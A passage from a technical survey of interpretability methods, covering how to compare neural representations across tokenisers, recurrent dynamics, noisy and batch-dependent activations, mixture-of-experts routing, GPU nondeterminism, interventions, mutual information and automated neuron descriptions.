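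Averages have another drawback when texts differ in length, because unrelated long texts can have more similar averages than unrelated short ones. Suppose each token's row is the same vector of length 1 plus independent noise of length 2. Averaging over n tokens divides the noise's length by √n, so the cosine between the averages of two unrelated texts is about 1/(1 + 4/n). This is 0.5 for texts of 4 tokens and 0.9 for texts of 36.

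*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proposes avoiding this effect by calculating CKA at matching token positions. But this gives a score of 0.9997 for English and French sentences in the model Mistral-7B. The tenth token of an English sentence often does not correspond to the tenth token of its translation, so a score this high probably reflects something other than shared meaning.

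### How many data points a text is worth

Keeping every token makes a dataset look larger than it is. Neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical, and all the tokens of a text share its topic, language and style. As a rough guide, suppose that each text has n tokens and that the quantity a researcher is averaging has correlation r between any two tokens of the same text. Then N tokens give about as much precision as

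N / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 1,000 texts of 500 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, the 500,000 tokens are worth about 9,800.

The error bounds in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* assume independent inputs. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so counting each one as a separate input would make the bounds too narrow. A simple fix is to draw one random token from each text. Patches from the same photograph cause the same problem in convolutional networks.

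### Aligning different tokenisers

To compare two language models token by token, a researcher needs matching rows. But models often have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokeniser may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9".

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) solves this by matching text. Its algorithm goes through both token sequences and compares the next token from each. If they differ, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two texts match. It then keeps only the values at the last token of each side, so the value at "1989" in one model is paired with the value at the final "9" in the other. This makes sense for causal models, because both prefixes end at the same character.

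The algorithm fully aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Most failures were chats with special characters. When the algorithm fails, it discards the rest of the text. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the method to four or five models at once and reports some failures in scripts such as Khmer and Lao, where some tokenisers split a single character across several tokens.

Another method pairs each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) does this to learn a mapping between two models' final layers. This method is simpler, but it can pair unequal prefixes. If the first model splits "1989" into "198" and "9" and the second keeps it as one token, the method pairs both "198" and "9" with "1989", although the prefix ending in "198" lacks the last digit.

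*ABLE* (2026) converts token scores to word scores instead. It divides each token's score evenly among its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. Adding these scores is reasonable because they are attributions, which measure how much each token contributed to an output. Adding a neuron's activations would be harder to justify, because a word's total could depend on how many tokens it has. Researchers who reduce each text to one row do not need to align tokens.

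### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and its neurons' values at each step feed into the next. A minimal example is a single neuron with the rule

h(t) = 0.5h(t − 1) + x(t)

where x(t) is the input at step t and the starting value h(0) is 0. After the inputs 1 and 0, the neuron's value is 0.5. After 0 and 0 it is 0. The latest input is the same in both cases, so the neuron is not a function of the latest input. It is a function of the whole sequence so far, much like a neuron in a causal language model, as long as the starting value is fixed.

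The representation matrix can therefore have one row for each step of each sequence, as in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025). But the usual similarity scores ignore the order of the steps, because shuffling the rows of both matrices in the same way does not change the scores.

A second neuron, k(t) = x(t), has no memory. If the first neuron receives the inputs 1, 0, 0 and the second receives 1, 0.5, 0.25, both produce the values 1, 0.5, 0.25. The first neuron's values come from a fading memory, while the second neuron copies its input. Giving both neurons the same inputs would reveal the difference. This is easy with artificial networks, but neuroscientists often do not know what signals a brain region is receiving.

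### Comparing dynamics

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how the states of two systems change over time. It works as follows:

1. Join each recorded state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector. With enough earlier states, a linear rule can describe even a nonlinear system well.
2. Reduce these vectors to their main directions, and find the matrix that best predicts each vector from the one before it.
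3. Measure the distance between the two systems' matrices, A and B, as the smallest value of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.

In the last step, C⁻¹ converts a state of the first system to the second system's coordinates, B moves it forward one step, and C converts it back.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks that had learned to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve the task in the same way, with one stable state for each of the eight possible memories. A comparison of snapshots still grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero between the networks, and a classifier using these distances told the architectures apart barely better than chance.

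Networks can also solve this task by storing the memories without stable states. Qian and Pehlevan obtained such solutions by penalising networks during training for activity that resembled an ordinary network's. On a different task, adding up a signal over time, the DSA distances between penalised and ordinary networks were much larger than those among ordinary networks.

Ostrow and colleagues also tested the opposite case, with three kinds of noisy network that follow different rules. They adjusted the inputs so that the networks' average paths were indistinguishable. Comparing snapshots of the averages could not separate the three kinds, while DSA separated them almost perfectly. The noise helped DSA distinguish them because a random push away from the average path fades differently under different rules.

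Without noise, DSA can fail in such cases. For the neurons h and k above, each value after the first is half the one before, so the best prediction rule is "multiply by 0.5" for both, and the DSA distance is zero. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *InputDSA* by fitting the effect of the inputs separately. For h and k, this gives the correct memory factors of 0.5 and 0. They also simulated systems with two kinds of internal dynamics and two kinds of response to input, and measured how well each method grouped systems with the same internal dynamics. DSA scored 0.6 and InputDSA 0.94, where 1 is best. InputDSA requires the inputs or a reasonable substitute for them.

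Researchers also have to choose how many earlier states to include. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that this can be difficult, because too short a history can miss nonlinear behaviour. Short sequences limit the options, as in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which applies DSA to networks with six-step inputs. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) avoids the issue by working directly with each model's governing equations, so it can only be used when those equations are available.

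A more basic objection is that two systems with equivalent dynamics need not be related by a rotation, as *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows. Dynamics are equivalent, in the sense that DSA is meant to detect, if relabelling the states of one system turns its rule into the other's. For example, replacing a with a + b turns the rule that takes (a, b) to (0.5a + 0.3b, 0.2b) into one that multiplies the two coordinates by 0.5 and 0.2. No rotation can do this, so a direct comparison of the two matrices gives a distance above zero.

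Ostrow and colleagues had noted that C could be any invertible matrix. That would fix this example, but the result would no longer be a proper distance. Godara and colleagues also show that the reverse error is possible, since a rotation can match the matrices of systems that no relabelling connects. They conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems have the same dynamics. Their alternative searches only through changes of coordinates that come from relabellings. It recognised equivalent systems that DSA missed, but in every experiment they gave it a family of candidates that included the correct relabelling, and nobody would know such a family in advance for two trained networks.

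## Activations that the input alone does not fix

Treating a neuron as a function of the input assumes that, in a given network, the neuron always has the same value for the same input. In practice the value often also depends on something else, such as random noise or the other inputs processed at the same time. The usual solution is to hold this extra quantity fixed or count it as part of the input.

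### Random units

Dropout is a training method that sets each neuron to zero with some probability, such as one half, and scales up the remaining neurons to compensate. The random selection is new on each run. On the input 11, the hidden neurons of Network A, the first of the two XOR networks, normally have the values 2 and 1. With a dropout probability of one half, h1 is either 0 or 4 and h2 is either 0 or 2. The output, h1 − 2h2, is therefore 0 with probability one half, and 4 or −4 with probability one quarter each.

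When a run involves random choices, a neuron's activation depends on them as well as on the input x. If ε stands for all of these choices, the neuron computes φ(x, ε), which has one value for each pair of x and ε. Researchers usually remove ε by switching dropout off after training. They can also fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

Some networks need noise even after training. A variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short list of numbers, calculates a mean and a spread for each number, then draws the number at random from that distribution. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random pixels and removing noise in many steps. Its neurons are functions of the current noisy image, the step number and any text prompt. The prompt doesn't determine the noisy image, so a researcher who wants to repeat a measurement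 has to save that image or reuse the random seed.

Another option is to average the neuron's activation over the noise, as Kriegeskorte and Wei do for tuning curves. This can give a different function from switching the noise off. In the dropout example, both methods give an output of 0. But if the output neuron has a ReLU, its four possible values become 0, 4, 0 and 0, which average to 1, while its output without dropout is still 0.

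A neuron's average activations also don't show how well it distinguishes between inputs. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on one image and 2 on another, with Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single activation is almost always enough to tell which image the network received. With a standard deviation of 2, the best guess from a single activation is wrong about 40% of the time.

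Correlations between neurons also matter, and each neuron's average value doesn't show them. If two neurons share the same noise and only one responds to the image, subtracting one value from the other removes the noise. If both respond equally, subtraction removes the response too, and averaging the two values doesn't reduce the noise.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) treat a noisy layer as a function that assigns a probability distribution to each input. They compare two such layers by measuring the distance between their distributions for each input and taking the root mean square of these distances. The final distance is the smallest value over all rotations of one layer's neurons. Without noise, it becomes the Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the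 best rotation.

Their main measure of the distance between distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance. It is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single neuron with Gaussian noise, it equals

√((μ1 − μ2)² + (σ1 − σ2)²)

where μ1 and μ2 are the means and σ1 and σ2 the standard deviations. If two neurons both have a mean of 1, but standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the distance is 1.5. A comparison of their means would give 0.

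With several neurons, the squared distance still has one part for the means and one for the noise, which now includes correlations between neurons. Duong and colleagues can therefore use either part alone or combine them. They assume Gaussian noise because estimating the distance without this assumption takes too many samples. Halving the error with n neurons would take about 2^n times as many. They also offer another measure, the energy distance, which doesn't assume Gaussian noise and needs far fewer samples.

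They first tested the method on 99 artificial networks with two neurons each. The networks had the same average responses up to rotation, but their noise varied in size and correlation. Standard similarity scores such as CKA could not recover these differences. Comparing only the noise also failed, because a 90-degree rotation can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The distance that combines average responses and noise correctly arranged the networks by noise size and correlation.

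Their study of 31 mice suggests that noise is worth comparing in brains too. In recordings from the visual cortex, the animals differed about as much in their noise as in their average responses, and the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated. The differences in noise were larger when the mice saw simple striped patterns, and the differences in average responses were larger when they saw natural scenes.

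Duong and colleagues also compared 1,800 variational autoencoders. Including the noise often made it easier to predict a network's training method from its nearest neighbours. Its random seed could often be predicted from the neighbours too, so the networks' features may depend on arbitrary starting conditions. The averages differed more than the noise among trained autoencoders, but less among untrained ones. Duong and colleagues point out the similarity to the mouse results for natural scenes and striped patterns. However, the similarity is in a single ratio, which could have different causes in brains and in autoencoders.

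The method also works for networks without random units if the experimenter adds noise to the input. In a comparison of 339 image classifiers, using only the noise arranged the networks differently than using only the averages.

### Batch normalisation

Computers usually process several inputs together, in a batch. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's pre-activation z using the mean μ and variance σ² of that neuron's pre-activations across the batch:

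z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that γ is 1, β is 0 and δ is small enough to ignore, and that a neuron has z = 3 on a photograph of a dog in a batch of two. If the other input has z = 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the dog's value becomes (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If the other input has z = 5, the mean is 4 and the dog's value becomes −1. After a ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 for the photograph in the first batch and 0 for the same photograph in the second. In any batch of two, the larger value becomes 1 and the smaller one −1, however far apart they were.

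During training, batch normalization makes a neuron's activation for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. When training ends, the network normally switches to a fixed mean and variance estimated over many training batches. If these are 2 and 4, a dog image with a value of 3 before normalization always gets (3 − 2)/√4 = 0.5. Normalization is then a fixed linear rescaling that can be merged with the neuron's weights and bias, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear again. A researcher who forgets to make this switch before recording activations will get values that depend on how the probe dataset was divided into batches.

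### Experts with limited capacity

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer has several separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses one or a few experts for each token. If the router uses only the token's own values, its choice is a function of the text so far. But some models limit how many tokens an expert can process at once.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which splits images into patches and treats each patch as a token, sets the capacity of an expert to

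B = round(kNPC/E)

where N is the number of images in the batch, P the number of tokens per image, k the number of experts chosen for each token, and E the total number of experts. C is a factor that provides spare capacity when it is above 1. For two images of four tokens each, with four experts, k = 1 and C = 1, each expert can process two tokens. Suppose that the first image sends two tokens to a particular expert. If the second image sends none, the expert processes both. If the second image also sends two, two of the four tokens have to miss out.

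In *Switch Transformers* (2021), a token sent to an expert that is already at capacity skips the expert and continues unchanged to the next layer, which can change the value of every later neuron that reads this token. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, point out that such a model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for each input in it. In some designs, the experts instead choose the tokens with the highest scores. A later token can then displace an earlier one from the same text, so a neuron's value at the earlier token is not a function of the prefix alone.

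One solution is to give the experts enough capacity for every token, and another is to let tokens compete only with others from the same input. Puigcerver and colleagues avoid competition by giving each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in an image. The result depends only on that image, but an expert's neuron then has a value for each weighted average rather than for each token.

### Neurons that did not run

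Even with unlimited capacity, most experts do not run on a given token. Applying their neurons' local rules to the token would still give values, but the network never calculates them. Researchers have to decide what to enter for these neurons in the activation vector.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure a neuron's contribution to the layer's output as the product of its activation, the router's weight for its expert, and the length of its vector of outgoing weights. The router's weight is zero for an expert that does not run, so this measure in effect assigns zero to each of that expert's neurons.

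*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) treats a neuron's value as missing on tokens that the router did not send to its expert, and leaves those tokens out of its analysis of that expert. If a neuron has the values 4 and 2 on two tokens and its expert does not run on two others, its average is 3 if those two tokens are left out and 1.5 if they count as zeros.

Recording zeros for tokens that an expert doesn't process is reasonable for measuring how much a neuron contributes, but it can create misleading correlations. For example, two neurons with positive values, in experts that never process the same token, might have activation vectors (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which have a correlation of −0.74. The correlation would be negative whatever the neurons detected, because one is always zero when the other is positive. If those zeros are treated as missing values instead,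 the neurons have no tokens in common and their correlation is undefined.

The choice also affects what the two papers' results mean. Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The contribution score includes routing, which favors neurons in frequently chosen experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received, and samples from the same domain still shared more neurons than samples from different domains.

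Herbst and colleagues found that a single expert neuron often identified a concept better than any single neuron in a comparable model without experts. But the expert neurons only had to recognise the concept among tokens that the router had already selected, and the researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. Their result therefore applies only to the tokens each expert receives, and the same neurons might do worse on unfiltered text.

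### Rounding and server load

A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A neuron's pre-activation is a long sum, and a graphics processor (GPU) often splits such sums into parts.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this can matter. They ran language models in 12 settings that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable next token, so in theory the setting should have made no difference. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings, or about three of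 the competition's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to parallel calculations that finish at different times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes this explanation and argues that it is not the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. The order changes because GPU programs split sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size on a public server depends on how many other people are using it.

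Besides the input, the activation therefore depends mostly on the size of the batch, whereas in batch normalisation it depends on the batch's contents. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes this effect from true variation between identical runs, which it describes as uncommon when modern language models process text.

Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

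Later work has tried to reduce this slowdown. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests at once and found that when only one needed a repeatable answer, the speed for all of them fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens with the ordinary fast programs, then checks them in groups of fixed size and returns to the last correct token after a mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size.

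Fixing the batch size is not always enough. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of two popular programs for running language models gave next-token scores that matched in every bit. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B and the same settings, it matched in 193 of 296 tests with different batches, and in none of 90 tests that split the prompt into chunks of different sizes. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 tests, but its guarantee applies only to one configuration of model, number format and hardware.

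For most neurons, these rounding differences are too small to matter. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used activations to check whether a company was running the model it advertised. With just two tokens, they could distinguish ordinary rounding differences from the effect of compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, almost without error. Rounding alone would hardly change a correlation over thousands of inputs. A mixture-of-experts model can be an exception, since a tiny change in the router's scores may send a token to a different expert. Researchers who need exact repeatability can record the hardware, software and batch size, or calculate with 32-bit numbers.

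### Generated text

Rounding has larger effects when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting. In another, it assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it produced "have" instead. Gond and colleagues found that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but that once one token differed, most later tokens did too.

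Most models also choose tokens at random on purpose. Karvonen and colleagues describe a common method, which draws a random number zi for each possible token and selects the token with the largest value of

ℓi + T × zi

Here ℓi is the model's score for token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At T = 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score. With a fixed seed, the random numbers are the same every time, so only differences in the scores can change the choice. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when a second computer repeated the process with the same seed.

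When a model samples its output randomly, a neuron's value at the 200th generated token is a function of the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling. It is also an ordinary function of the prompt plus the first 200 generated tokens. The simplest way to remove the randomness is therefore to save the generated text and include it in the input with the prompt. Researchers can then also compare two models on the same text, even though the models would have written different answers to the prompt.

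Reading the saved text back in still doesn't reproduce the activations bit for bit. A model generates tokens one at a time but reads a finished text in parallel, using different GPU programs. In Qin and colleagues' tests of vLLM's default mode with Llama3.1-8B, only 53 of 384 sets of scores matched exactly between generating and rereading.

### Setting a neuron's value

Researchers sometimes change a neuron's value to see what effect it has. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and replace a neuron's value with the value it had on another. In steering, they add a constant to a neuron's value or along a direction. The values of later neurons then depend on both the input and the intervention, so their functions need another argument.

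A causal model can describe this. It has a set of variables and an equation that calculates each variable from its direct causes. In a neural network, the variables are the inputs and neurons, and the equations are the local rules. Setting a neuron to a value means replacing its equation with that value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

For example, Network A has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 on the input 11, and its output is 0. If a researcher sets h2 to 0, its value on 01, the output becomes 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. No input to Network A produces the pair (2, 0), because h2 is always at least h1 − 1. The researcher therefore has to predict this result from the output neuron's local rule rather than from its function of the input.

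Interventions can also reveal differences between networks that have identical outputs. The following table shows what happens in each XOR network if its first hidden neuron is always 0:

| Input | Normal output of A and B | A with h1 = 0 | B with g1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Network B loses only its response to 10, because g2 still detects 01. Network A loses its responses to both 10 and 01, and its output on 11 becomes negative because h1 no longer offsets h2.

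The effect of changing a property can depend on how the researcher changes it. In Network A, the direction h1 − h2 equals logical OR. On the input 00, setting h1 to 1 changes this direction from 0 to 1 and also changes the output from 0 to 1. Replacing both hidden values with those for 11, which are 2 and 1, also changes the direction to 1 but leaves the output at 0. A description such as "set OR to 1" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what happens to the other directions.

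### When the input fixes too much

Researchers have used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to measure how much a layer retains about its input. But in a deterministic network, where layers have no noise, this mutual information is often infinite or the same for all weights.

A neuron might output x/2, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. The first binary digit of x narrows it down to half the interval, the second to a quarter, and so on. The neuron's exact output reveals infinitely many digits of x, so the mutual information between the two is infinite, as it would be if the neuron output x/1000. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can store information in arbitrarily small differences between activations.

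With a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite and often constant. If a layer gives each of m equally likely inputs a different representation, the representation determines the input and the mutual information is log2 m bits. Layers with strictly increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, do this for almost all possible weights.

ReLU layers can be an exception because ReLU turns every negative value into zero. Network A's hidden layer has the same activations for 01 and 10, and Network B's has the same activations for 00 and 11, so each layer has 1.5 bits of information about the four inputs instead of 2.

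This problem affected a prominent theory of deep learning. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that layers lose information about the input during training, an effect they called compression. To measure this, they divided each neuron's range into bins and recorded only which bin each value fell into. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same network, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs. With small bins, the estimated mutual information between the input and a layer stayed close to 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, throughout training. It rose and fell only with larger bins. The true mutual information could not have changed, so they concluded that the earlier results had measured how closely the layer's values cluster together.

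One proposal is to add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during training as well as measurement. The noise hides small differences between activations, so the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite and depends on the weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work that added noise or bins only for the measurement. When the noise is part of the network, the mutual information describes the signals that later layers receive.

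Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. When noise barely blurs the neuron's four outputs, the mutual information is close to 2 bits. As training pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together, the noise makes them indistinguishable. If they merged completely, only 0.81 bits would remain.

A noisy network can substitute for an ordinary one only if the two behave alike. Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifiers made about 50 errors on the validation images, both without noise and with noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. At 0.5, they made 2,200 errors. The method also needs many samples. For one of their small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, although they found the estimate was stable with 4 million.

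Their experiments also cast doubt on the idea that compression helps a network handle new data. One network compressed its inputs while its error on test data was rising. A version trained in a way that limited clustering showed almost no compression and was slightly more accurate (98% against 97%).

For larger networks without noise, Goldfeld and colleagues suggest measuring clustering directly. Bins can work for individual neurons, but they become uninformative for wide layers. Even with only two bins per neuron, a layer of 128 neurons has 2^128 possible combinations, so nearly all of the 10,000 digit images had a unique combination. The distances between the images' representations were more informative. In the classifier's later layers, representations of the same digit moved closer together during training, and those of different digits became easier to separate.

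## Describing a neuron's function in words

An activation vector shows how a neuron responds to each probe input, but researchers usually want a shorter description, such as "responds to dogs". This description stands for a simple function that approximates the neuron's function. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that looking for one is roughly machine learning in reverse. The search starts with a trained network and looks for a human concept that fits one of its neurons, whereas training starts with the concept and adjusts a network to fit it.

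### Concepts as functions

Yan and colleagues define a concept as a function c that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. If people label the inputs, c is always 0 or 1. The researcher chooses a list C of candidate concepts and a measure of similarity, evaluates the neuron's function f and every candidate on the probe dataset, and selects

ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), over all c in C

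which means the candidate with the highest similarity to f.

On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neuron h1 of Network A has the activation vector (0, 1, 1, 2). Suppose the candidate descriptions are "the first input is 1", with the values (0, 0, 1, 1), logical OR, with (0, 1, 1, 1), and logical AND, with (0, 0, 0, 1). Their correlations with h1 are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.82. OR and AND tie for the highest correlation, but neither is right, because h1 counts the ones in the input. The search returns the candidate with the highest correlation even when the list contains no good description.

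### Inputs that maximise a neuron

An older method needs no list of concepts. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan proposed finding the input that gives a neuron its highest value among all inputs of a fixed length ρ:

x* = arg max f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

As Feucht and Bau explain, the search starts with an arbitrary image and improves it step by step using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the neuron's row of effective weights on the flat piece that contains the current image.

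For g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) in Network B and ρ = 1, the maximising input is (0.71, −0.71), where g1 equals 1.41. Without a fixed length there would be no maximum, because doubling this input doubles g1. The result correctly shows that x1 raises g1 and x2 lowers it, but it is not one of the binary inputs. The search can also get stuck at points such as (0, 1), where the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so maximising the pre-activation is safer.

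In a network for handwritten digits, Erhan's method produced pictures of lines and curves in particular positions for early neurons and of whole digits for late ones. Chris Olah and colleagues combined many later refinements of the method in 2017, and the OpenAI Microscope website shows the resulting pictures for every neuron of several networks.

A simpler alternative is to sort a neuron's activation vector and look at the inputs that produced the highest values. These top-activating examples are real photographs or sentences, so they are easier to interpret than an optimised image, but someone still has to work out what they have in common.

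### Overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (2017) automated this step for image networks. Its probe dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts of objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). The method examines one channel at a time:

1. Record the channel's map for every image.
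2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Call the channel a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

If the channel marks 10 pixels, the label "cat" covers 20, and 5 pixels are in both groups, the IoU is 5/25 = 0.2.

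*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low, and that even the best examples shown have an IoU of only 0.3. IoUs are low partly because the channel marks only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1 even when every marked pixel belongs to the concept. A low IoU can therefore mean that the channel responds to only a small part of what the label covers. *Network Dissection* reports that its qualitative results do not depend on the cut-off. A more serious limitation, which it acknowledges, is that a channel for a concept missing from Broden will score badly.

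Later methods rely less on human labels. A follow-up by some of the same researchers used a separate model to label the pixels. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, so any list of words can supply the candidate descriptions.

### Descriptions written by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, dropped the list and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, describe all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 received text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the neuron's value at each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only this description to predict the neuron's values on other excerpts. The description's score was the correlation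 between the predicted and actual values.

According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in one layer was 0.147. Scores also fell sharply when GPT-4 described neurons in larger models.

Even the high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and half of the words and phrases that activated them did not fit. One neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

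This could happen because each score came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead chose test words from the description, so they would have tested "2001" right away.

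Current methods still follow this pattern but cost much less. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a model write a one-sentence description based on up to five top examples, then sort new examples by whether they fit it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies similar methods to visual neurons in monkeys, using computer models of the neurons to test the descriptions.

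Some newer systems also run experiments. MAIA (2024), which Atkinson and Feucht describe as a successor to the GPT-4 method, lets a model generate and edit images, measure a neuron's responses and plan further tests. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) group a neuron's top images by similarity, propose concepts for each group and use an image generator to make new examples of each concept. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both seemed to fit the top images, but the neuron responded strongly to 98% of the new images for the first concept and only 26% for the second.

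On average, 86% of images generated from Ji and colleagues' concepts activated the corresponding neurons in one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Their method uses the same test to reject concepts, which may account for part of this advantage.

### How far to trust the best match

A similarity measured on a probe dataset is only an estimate. If a researcher compares a neuron with many concepts, one of them may also come first by luck. Yan and colleagues account for this with a bound that holds for the whole list at once. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which a yes-or-no neuron and a concept agree, all the measured values are within

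r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2m))

of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |C| is the number of concepts and m the number of independent inputs. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) = 10.6, so r = √(10.6/20,000) = 0.023. For a single concept, the margin was 0.014. The selected concept's true accuracy is therefore at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list, because the dataset may overstate the first by 0.023 and understate the second by as much.

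The bound is much weaker for AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept gives the neuron a higher value than a random input without it. If a share ρ of the inputs contains the concept, the bound becomes

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)m))

For a concept with a frequency of 0.001, only 10 of the 10,000 inputs contain it, and the margin is r = √(10.6/19.98) = 0.73. AUROC lies between 0 and 1, and guessing gives 0.5, so a margin that wide gives almost no information about the true value. This is a worst case, but AUROC also had much larger errors than IoU in a simulation with a concept this rare.

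Accuracy has a tight bound, but it is a poor measure for rare concepts. In the same simulation, the neuron was on for 5% of inputs and the concept was present in 0.1%. The concept's accuracy as a description of the neuron was 95.1%, but a concept that never occurred would have scored 95%.

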